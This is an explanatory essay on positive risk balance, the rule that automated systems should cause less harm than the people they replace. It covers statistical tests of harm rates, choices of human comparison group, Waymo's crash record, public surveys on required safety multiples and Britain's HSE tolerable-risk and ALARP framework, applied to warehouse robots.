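Positive risk balance is the rule that an automated system must cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. It began with self-driving cars. In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a panel that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives to write ethical guidelines for them. The panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), concluded that the state should license automated driving only if it can be expected to do less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". The panel thought that if automated driving meets this condition, unavoidable risks are no reason to withhold a licence. French railways use a similar rule, GAME, to compare a new system with an old one.

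The panel did not specify which human drivers it meant. A drunk teenager driving at two in the morning is far more likely to crash than a sober commuter on a familiar road. Risk also varies among warehouse workers. Statistics alone can't determine which comparison group to use, and the choice can make a robot's target several times stricter.

### The rule as a statistical test

Nobody knows a robot's true harm rate, so a regulator has to decide how much evidence of "less harm" is enough. One way to write the rule is

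U < H

where H is the human harm rate and U is the 95% upper confidence bound on the robot's harm rate. If the robot runs for *n* hours, U is 3.0/*n* with no injuries, 4.7/*n* with one, 6.3/*n* with two and 7.8/*n* with three.

The like-for-like benchmark for warehouse work is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries to other people per hour, assuming that colleagues cause 5% of warehouse injuries. A robot that injured one person in a million hours would have an estimated rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, slightly below the benchmark. But U would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the robot would fail the test. It would have to run for 4.3 million hours with only one injury to pass. Failing means only that the manufacturer hasn't yet shown the robot to be safer than a worker, not that the robot is more dangerous. The test puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer because other people get hurt if the manufacturer is wrong.

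H is also uncertain, so a stricter test would use its lower bound. Doing so makes little difference when H comes from national statistics with thousands of cases. The bigger problem is that H may depend on a guess, such as the 5% share in the warehouse benchmark.

Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) includes a worked example by the safety consultancy exida, which starts from the hypothesis that the automated system is no better than human drivers and tests whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. From 2014 to 2019, German motorways averaged 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths and 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour of driving, assuming a mean speed of 100 km/h. That is one death per 7.1 million hours, so an automated car would need to drive about 21 million hours without a death to pass the test.

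In a simulation of other cars cutting in, exida could not reject the hypothesis across the full range of traffic conditions, but it could after limiting the most dangerous ones. The second result had very high statistical confidence, mostly because a computer can do so many runs. exida had to choose the inputs from experience because carmakers had not released their fleet data.

The motorway figure is 8.5 times the US death rate at work. A warehouse robot that killed people as often per hour as German motorway traffic would be far more dangerous than the job it took over. H therefore has to come from the activity the robot replaces.

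### From the rule to a development procedure

Before launch there are no injuries to count and few hours of real use, so engineers in the German car industry have turned positive risk balance into a procedure that begins at the design stage. They adapted it from PrOACT-URL, a European method for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines. The manufacturer defines the problem and the objectives, describes the alternative (here, traffic without the system), estimates the consequences, weighs the trade-offs and reports the uncertainty. The licensing authority then decides how much risk it will tolerate and whether its decision is consistent with earlier ones. After launch the manufacturer monitors the cars and corrects its mistakes.

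Much of the difficulty is in choosing the human baseline. If the automated system never exceeds 130 km/h, the engineers still count human crashes at 180 km/h, because the system prevents them by driving more slowly. Similarly, if a robot never lifts a bin above waist height, the human baseline should include injuries from bins that workers drop from shoulder height, provided the warehouse stops using its high shelves and doesn't leave those lifts to people.

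The target also depends on the year used for comparison. German motorways had one fatal crash per 591 million km in the worst year the engineers examined and one per 782 million km in the best. Two companies developing the same system in different years could face targets that differed by a third. The engineers average five years and require the system to beat that average by two standard deviations. They add another factor for uncertainty about the design, much as drug regulators use a factor of ten when they have poor data on doses. These margins allow for measurement error but not for any extra safety the public may demand from machines.

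BMW applies the method throughout development. Its engineers divide the overall target among driving situations, check each one in simulations and road tests, and add up the results. In a published example, a hypothetical motorway system passed because crashes fell by 31.8% overall. But it did no better than human drivers, or slightly worse, when it met a jaywalking pedestrian or the end of a traffic jam, although it hit pedestrians less hard. It also crashed more often when it had to brake to a stop in its lane and no driver took over.

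### Candidate comparison groups

The table shows an imaginary warehouse workforce. Its average matches the like-for-like benchmark, but a few people cause much of the harm.

| Workers | Share of hours | Injuries to others per million hours | Share of injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performers | 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Careful | 50% | 0.5 | 23% |
| Often hurried | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| New, exhausted or reckless | 10% | 5.1 | 46% |

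The next table shows the target that follows from each comparison group. The "careful and competent" row combines the first two groups above, and the last column assumes 50 robots working 20 hours a day.

| Comparison group | Target per hour | Injury-free hours needed | Time for 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 million | 7.5 years |
| Average worker with modern safety equipment | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 million | 9 years |
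| Careful and competent worker | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 million | 20 years |
| Best performers | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million | 41 years |

**The average worker** is the right choice if the aim is to reduce total harm to others and the robots replace a cross-section of the staff. But a robot that only matches the average is more dangerous than the people who do 70% of the hours. If the warehouse used it to replace careful workers, injuries from that work would more than double. This could easily happen if, for instance, experienced staff took redundancy and the newest stayed.

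**The careful and competent worker** is the comparison group with the strongest basis in law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, which is close to positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a related option, comparing the cars only with unimpaired drivers.

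Nobody publishes an injury rate for careful people. British law uses the standard of a careful driver to judge conduct, and a careful driver can still crash. To calculate a rate, researchers would have to remove careless drivers from the crash count and also remove the miles those drivers covered without crashing, which nobody records. The standard is easier to apply to specific situations. For example, a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping compares the car's reactions with those of a competent and careful driver. A tester could do the same for a robot by measuring how soon an attentive worker with a bin stops when somebody steps out from behind a shelf, and requiring the robot to stop at least as soon.

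Workers' experience is easier to record than how careful they are. New workers are usually hurt more often than people who have done a job for years. If people in their first year worked 20% of the hours and had three times the injury rate of everyone else, leaving them out of the comparison group would make the target 1.4 times stricter. But these records show who gets hurt, and newcomers may not injure their colleagues at three times the rate that others do. The type of experience also matters. The die-casting operator killed in 1984 had long experience in his trade but was new to robots.

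A manufacturer might argue that its robots should get the same allowance as new workers because they will also improve. Employers accept a new worker's mistakes partly because they have no other way to get experienced staff. This argument is weaker for robots because a manufacturer can do much of a robot's training in simulation or behind a fence.

**The best performers** are hard to identify. At the average rate, about 96% of workers would not injure a colleague in 20 years, so a clean record is almost no evidence of how safe someone is. Choosing the people with no injuries would set the target at zero. A regulator wanting a demanding target could instead use the injury rate at the safest quarter of warehouses, averaged over several years, since a large site has enough injuries to measure.

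**The worker with modern safety equipment** matters because a warehouse can buy the equipment without buying the robot. The table assumes that the equipment prevents a fifth of injuries, based on a figure for cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), insurance researchers found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that the newest cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, though with rounding the reduction could be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Some of the difference may also come from who buys new cars.

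Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show what can go wrong without this comparison. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. A human driver with the same brakes would do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gained from the brakes offsets the computer's mistakes. They cite data on early users of one automation feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. A warehouse that fitted its forklifts with pedestrian sensors in the month its robots arrived could make the same mistake and credit the robots with a drop in injuries that was due to the sensors.

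### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact* is the best-documented comparison of a machine with humans. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
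| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The serious-injury figures imply that the cars had three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By the test above, the upper bound on the cars' crash rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. The cars would therefore pass even against a group of drivers several times safer than average. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, the cars drove for about 18 million hours, nearly 280 times the hours Agility has logged with its humanoids.

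Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where the company's cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would have made humans look almost twice as safe.

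Finally, they raised the human rate for reported injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. They did not correct the serious-injury rate, which probably favours the humans. However, they left a crash out of Waymo's serious-injury count if they had not obtained the police report in time. Three missing crashes would double Waymo's rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

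The human benchmark varies widely by location. It is 6.71 reported injuries per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Similarly, a robot maker that compared its robots in a quiet warehouse with a national average could get a flattering result because of the setting.

In its own study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

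The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies log even trivial scrapes. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from all companies, qualified. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different outcomes and periods, but the gap is still a reason not to sum up a machine's safety in one percentage. Electrek also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, against 8% of human crashes, so slower roads may account for some of the difference in severity.

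Waymo compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to know how they change the status quo. Its other research uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

A driverless taxi mostly replaces a professional driver, however, and Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends that New York require a comparison with for-hire drivers. This seems right in principle, but the report's own comparison failed. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet (Nessen 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The finding was based on three Waymo crashes and 16 by the for-hire fleet. In one of the three, a Tesla going 98 mph hit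 a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo that was waiting there (Miller 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Without that crash, the ratio falls to 1.0. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

Other writers disagree about whether the evidence already shows that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, thought in January that it did not. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence already pointed to an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes. The reply looks right about injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but deaths are still too rare to test separately. The injury results have also been stable, since an early study described in *Where ADS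 Crashes Differ* (2026) found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

The researchers in the IIHS study could not calculate the other robotaxi companies' crash rates because those companies did not publish their driverless mileage. Similarly, a robot's injury rate could not be compared with a human rate if its maker published injury reports but not operating hours.

### What an average can hide

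Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should have a positive risk balance, but don't think it is enough. One of their objections is that a lower average risk can hide more harm to vulnerable people. They imagine a case where automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote a less extreme case, in which the cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

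Robots can produce the same pattern. When the warehouse in the earlier example replaced half its staff, total injuries fell but each remaining worker's risk rose. The German Ethics Commission thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in unavoidable crashes could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Even the eventual victims would then have had reason to agree to it beforehand, as people do with vaccination. The workers who stay in the warehouse have no such reason to agree to the robots, because their own risk rises.

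A manufacturer can answer this objection by publishing results for each group. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so protecting car occupants did not make these groups less safe.

This answer requires a lot of data. Suppose visitors suffer 5% of the injuries that warehouse workers cause to others. The benchmark for harm to visitors would then be 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, and a robot would need to run for about 55 million hours without injuring a visitor to pass. Fifty robots would take 149 years to accumulate those hours. For small groups, a regulator will have to rely on design rules, such as keeping robots out of areas that visitors use, and on investigating injuries after launch.

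A defender of averages could also object that protecting every group gives each one a veto. If the figures in the pedestrian example were annual, rejecting the cars would result in a net 900 more deaths a year. Critics of averages would presumably want the manufacturer to fix the pedestrian problem first, so the disagreement is largely about how long to wait. A one-month delay, with about 75 more deaths, is much easier to defend than a ten-year delay, with 9,000.

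Koopman and Widen's other main objection concerns negligence, which means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. Suppose automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way could not excuse it by pointing to a good record, and it isn't obvious why a manufacturer should be able to.

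A manufacturer should have to repair a fault that makes its cars roll through stop signs, even if people do the same and withdrawing the cars would lead to ten deaths for every one that still occurs. Those facts are a strong argument against withdrawing the cars, but a poor reason to leave the fault in place, because a company can often correct a car's behaviour with an update, whereas no one can retrain every human driver overnight. Similarly, the maker of a robot that swings its arm at head height around a blind corner should have to fix it, even if nobody has been hurt and the fleet's injury rate is well below the human one.

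## Why the public asks machines to be safer than people

Under positive risk balance, a robot is acceptable if it causes even slightly less harm than the worker it replaces. Most people surveyed want machines to be considerably safer than that. Nearly all the data come from surveys about self-driving cars, so applying them to robots takes some guesswork.

### How much safer people want automated cars to be

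The best-known figure, that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers, comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added 549 people in South Korea.

The researchers calculated the multiples in these surveys from respondents' answers rather than asking for them directly. About half the respondents saw a series of death rates for ordinary traffic, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The others saw the same rates for self-driving traffic. Respondents marked each rate as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable, and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. They then compared the rates accepted by the same share of each group. In Korea, for example, half of the first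 group accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, while half of the second accepted only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The table gives the average ratio across acceptance levels from 30% to 80%.

| Outcome | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Respondents also rejected the current level of risk on their own roads. South Korea's actual road death rate was eight times the rate that half of the Koreans accepted from human drivers, and in China it was 90 times the accepted rate. Most of them presumably travel by road anyway, so their answers are a poor guide to the risks they accept in practice. The ratios may be more reliable than the rates themselves, because both groups answered the same questions.

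In a follow-up experiment, 120 Koreans imagined riding in a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They rated the risk about as acceptable as other participants had rated the risk of riding with an average taxi driver (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale). Liu and colleagues take this as support for the multiple. But they didn't test any level between equally safe and five times as safe, so a taxi twice as safe might have scored just as well.

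Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans more directly. In their first survey, 1,745 people stated the minimum safety they would require of a ride-sharing car. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. They answered on a slider from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none. Such a percentage converts to a multiple as follows:

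multiple = 1 / (1 − share of accidents avoided)

A self-driving car that avoids 10% of accidents is 1.1 times as safe as the average driver, and one that avoids 80% is five times as safe. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a car that avoided 10% of accidents.

A later experiment asked 1,925 online participants for a rank instead. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They wanted an above-average driver in either case, so only part of the demand was specific to machines. A high rank can also correspond to a modest multiple of average safety. In the imaginary warehouse workforce described earlier, a robot that injured slightly fewer than 0.5 people per million hours would be safer than 80% of the workers, but only a little over twice as safe as the average worker.

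### Surveys about robots

Recent surveys about robots measure whether people would welcome them, but none appears to have measured how many times safer than a person a robot must be. Acceptance depends heavily on the setting. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* reports on a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, commissioned by an automation company. Respondents were most accepting of robots in factories and warehouses, where 63% were comfortable with them, and consistently resisted them in care roles. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a survey of 10,294 people in China, household robots were the most acceptable of eleven uses of AI, averaging 5.66 out of 7, though some respondents may have been thinking of robot vacuum cleaners.

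People can welcome a robot without consenting to a given injury rate. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, a small interview study, participants with children at home weren't particularly worried about the robot because they expected someone to have made it safe before it arrived. People who had not encountered a robot could be more nervous. One of the 25 Korean respondents in *Robots in the City* (2026) had watched videos of humanoids thrashing after a fall and worried about being near one.

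### Explanations for the higher demand

Many people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly better than average seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Shariff and colleagues found that the median American claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and that people who rated themselves higher demanded more of the car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a similar finding from a national survey, in which people preferred less automation for themselves than for others because they thought highly of their own driving.

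The experimental evidence gives less support to overconfidence as an explanation. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants in their last experiment about the tendency to overrate oneself. Those participants then ranked themselves about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not fall detectably. Overconfidence is an even weaker explanation for robots at work, because a person walking past a robot in an aisle isn't choosing between its skill at carrying bins and their own.

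Aversion to algorithms, a preference for a human over an equally good machine, has better experimental support. When researchers randomly assigned people to judge either a human or a machine of equal stated safety, participants judged the machine more harshly in both the American and the Asian studies. This shows that the aversion exists but not what causes it. In two experiments by Liu and colleagues, mostly with students, lower trust in the machine statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of its risk. The experiments measured trust but did not manipulate it, so the causal link is uncertain. Participants may also have doubted that the self-driving car was as safe as the questionnaire claimed, which would be reasonable for a new technology.

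People may also expect machines not to miss anything. Participants in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) rated an AI lower when it missed people who were hard to see, and only slightly lower still when it missed someone obvious. Those ratings can't show whether participants would have judged a human lookout less harshly.

The car experiments mostly rule out a common explanation, loss of control, for the gap they measured. The human alternative was a taxi or ride-sharing driver, so respondents were passengers either way, though a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down. Control may matter more at home. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, found that how much autonomy people wanted a robot to have depended on the task's risk and whether they trusted any outside operator. People could keep a sense of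 control by programming the robot themselves. However, the survey measured preferences for types of robot, not tolerable injury rates.

The evidence on blame is mixed. According to Rafe and Das, Shariff and colleagues traced the demand for safety partly to moral outrage at harm caused by machines, but the three American studies did not measure outrage. In contrast, an experiment by Awad and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that people blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes.

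The evidence is better for a related reaction, anger at being hurt by something that was supposed to protect you. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments in which people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. To avoid that risk of harm, they accepted an increase 100 times as large in the risk of being unprotected. A humanoid whose emergency stop made it fall on someone might well provoke the same anger.

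Dread of new hazards seems to affect people's behaviour more than their tolerance of risk. In the Korean experiment with equally safe taxis, average fear was 6.4 out of 10 for the self-driving taxi and 3.5 for the human-driven one. Fear helped explain why people were less willing to ride, but not why they found the risk less acceptable. Even the taxi that was five times as safe scored 5.4 for fear, so a stricter target may do little to make people comfortable around robots.

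### Which robot failures damage confidence

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to robot errors when money is at stake in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The bet and the rating together gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

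| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle and failed to grip it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.068). The evidence that participants regained confidence is much clearer. After two successful attempts, 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, although those who had seen an uncorrected failure remained slightly less confident than the rest.

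None of these failures hurt anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence would recover after an injury. It also measured whether people expected the robot to do its job rather than whether they felt safe beside it, and the two could conflict. A robot that freezes because someone has stepped into its path looks unreliable but may have prevented an injury. People could trip over a heavy bin that a robot has put in the wrong place, even if the robot looked competent because it moved smoothly. If workers judge robots as these participants did, they may complain about harmless stops and fail to report hazardous failures.

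### The effect of a multiple on a robot's target

The like-for-like benchmark for warehouse work is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries to other people per hour. Dividing it by five gives a target of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which takes five times as many injury-free hours to demonstrate under the rule of three. But the survey ratios closest to five were for deaths, so the lower ratios for injuries are a better match for this target.

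| Multiple | Target per hour | Injury-free hours needed | Time for 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal to the average worker) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 million | 7.5 years |
| 2.4 (injuries, China) | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 million | 18 years |
| 4.0 (injuries, South Korea) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million | 30 years |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 million | 37 years |

If the manufacturer instead counted hazardous failures, and one in 20 injured someone, as in the dropped-bin example, 50 robots could provide enough data to support the factor of five in just under two years.

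A safety target can easily include the same margin twice. The surveys compared machines with average drivers, but a target based on careful and competent workers is already 2.7 times stricter than the average. Dividing that target by five as well would make it more than 13 times stricter than the average, and 50 robots would need a century of injury-free work to meet it.

The statistical test also contains a margin, because a robot has to be about 4.3 times as safe as the benchmark to have an even chance of passing. Adding a factor of five would raise that requirement to more than 20 times as safe as the average worker. If people demand that robots be several times safer than humans mainly because they distrust claims about new machines, requiring strong evidence already addresses much of their concern.

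### Whether a standard should include the multiple

The argument against strict limits is that people keep getting hurt while regulators wait for safer machines. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

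This result assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road and that people keep buying them after the early crashes. The first assumption is weaker for robots that can train behind a fence. Waiting also harms different people. In the warehouse that replaced half its staff with robots, if the robots were twice as safe for bystanders as the workers they replaced, each year of delay would mean about 0.055 extra injuries to bystanders and 2.2 injuries to the workers who kept doing the lifting. Nearly all the harm from waiting would therefore be injuries like strained backs, and whether to count those is the same dispute as whether to credit a robot with the injuries it prevents.

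Defenders of a stricter limit reply that one bad accident can take a technology off the road. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gives the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company that won full approval to operate in San Francisco in August 2023 and lost its licence two months later, after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Kalra acknowledges this danger and thinks the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Bad publicity could have a similar effect in factories. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 1,150 people from the German working population read a positive or negative news article about factory robots. Perceived risk had more influence on how people judged the robots if they had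 read a negative article, and the more risk these readers saw, the less the benefits counted.

But making robots several times safer than people gives little protection against a backlash. Even if they were five times as safe as the average worker, 10,000 robots working full-time hours would still injure four or five people a year, and any one of those injuries could make the news. How a robot responds after an accident may matter as much as how rarely it has one. Participants in one of Krügel's studies strongly wanted automated cars to detect a collision and respond properly, and would pay for the technology. The Cruise accident did not end robotaxis, as Waymo kept expanding.

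The moral argument for a stricter limit is stronger, because a warehouse robot imposes risk on visitors who never agreed to it. Koopman and Widen add that releasing immature machines endangers people today for the sake of people who may benefit later, if the promised improvements arrive. This is a good reason for a margin, but not for the number five in particular. The American surveys asked about rides people would choose to take, which is almost the opposite of an imposed risk.

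It may be possible to make machines five times as safe as people. Shariff and colleagues thought in 2021 that public demands might be unrealistically high, but Waymo's injury-crash figures are already roughly four to six times better than those of human drivers. No humanoid robot has a comparable record.

Researchers also disagree about how much public opinion should count. Shariff and colleagues want policymakers to understand the public's biases but resist the more irrational ones. Krügel thinks that the people who bear the risks of traffic should have a say in how those risks are distributed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which it says no major jurisdiction has undertaken. Deliberation would probably be a better basis for a standard than the existing surveys, because participants could learn the drawbacks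 of a stricter limit before choosing one. Liu and colleagues did not intend their figures for immediate use in regulation.

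## Tolerable risk and the duty to reduce it further

Britain has already had a public debate about tolerable risk, over nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE, the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk and base them on public opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry. The document distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are content to leave it as it is. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

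HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach from nuclear power to work hazards in general. It would apply to robots in British warehouses, although local authorities generally inspect warehouses. HSE (2026) considers that existing law requires employers to manage the risks of using AI. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

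### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

An employer whose activity carries an unacceptable risk must make it safer or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. If the risk is tolerable, the employer must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Broadly acceptable risks are about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. The regulator doesn't usually ask for further precautions at that level, but the employer must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

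The framework combines three criteria that regulators have often used separately. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by limiting any one person's risk. On its own, it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, but does not limit the risk to any individual. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that this could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

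The framework uses equity to determine what level of risk is unacceptable. Below that level it relies mainly on utility, and technology is a secondary consideration throughout. On grounds of equity, the warehouse would have to protect the worker who stands where the robots unload, however much money the robots save. Utility would help determine how much the warehouse should spend on better sensors.

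### The limits in deaths per hour

HSE gives numerical limits only for deaths and treats them as guidelines. Workers should not have to tolerate a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000. For members of the public who bear a risk in society's wider interest, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. The table converts these figures to hourly rates at 2,000 hours a year and compares them with actual death rates at work, including the sector rates HSE published in July 2026.

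| Limit or actual rate | Yearly risk of death | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper limit for workers** | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Upper limit for the public** | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| British farming, forestry and fishing, 2025/26 | 1 in 12,400 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| British waste and recycling, 2025/26 | 1 in 18,300 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| US average, 2024 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ |
| British average, 2025/26 | 1 in 270,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
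| **Broadly acceptable** | 1 in 1 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The upper limit for workers is 270 times the average British death rate and 30 times the American one. Even in Britain's most dangerous sector, the death rate is within the limit for the public. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because they were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and partly because a hazard dangerous enough to reach them usually causes public concern, which often matters more than the numbers. Public concern can also lead to new rules when the risk is much lower. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although such deaths had been rare.

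The limits can be hard to meet, however, when many robots work around few people. The hourly figures in the table are per person-hour, but a robot's harm rate is per robot-hour. In the warehouse described at the start, 50 robots run for a total of 200,000 hours a year, and the worker at the conveyor has half the exposure. That worker's risk stays within 1 in 1,000 a year only if the robots cause no more than 1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour. If they caused as many deaths per robot-hour as American work causes per hour on average, the worker's risk would be about 1 in 600 a year.

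The warehouse could lower that figure by having staff take turns working near the conveyor, but this would not prevent any deaths. To avoid rewarding this, HSE normally assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who always works in the most exposed place.

It takes about six million robot operating hours without a death to support a claim that robots meet the upper limit for workers. The broadly acceptable level requires six billion hours, which would take 10,000 robots 300 years working full-time hours.

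### Pricing an extra safeguard

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

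Inspectors usually settle such questions by checking whether the employer follows good practice. If no good practice exists, or it doesn't go far enough, they compare costs and benefits. Suppose the warehouse is considering a separate person detector for each of its 50 robots, which would slow the robot near people regardless of its learned policy's output. The costs and injury rates in this example are assumptions, but the value of each injury is an official figure.

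The detectors cost £5,000 each to buy and fit, or £250,000 in total, and last ten years. Maintenance and slower deliveries cost another £25,000 a year, bringing the average to £50,000 a year. The warehouse may count lost output, but not the extra price of a luxury model when a standard one would do. It has to subtract any savings, such as those from fewer damaged goods. Whether it can afford the detectors is irrelevant, because HSE doesn't want struggling companies to have lower safety standards than rich ones.

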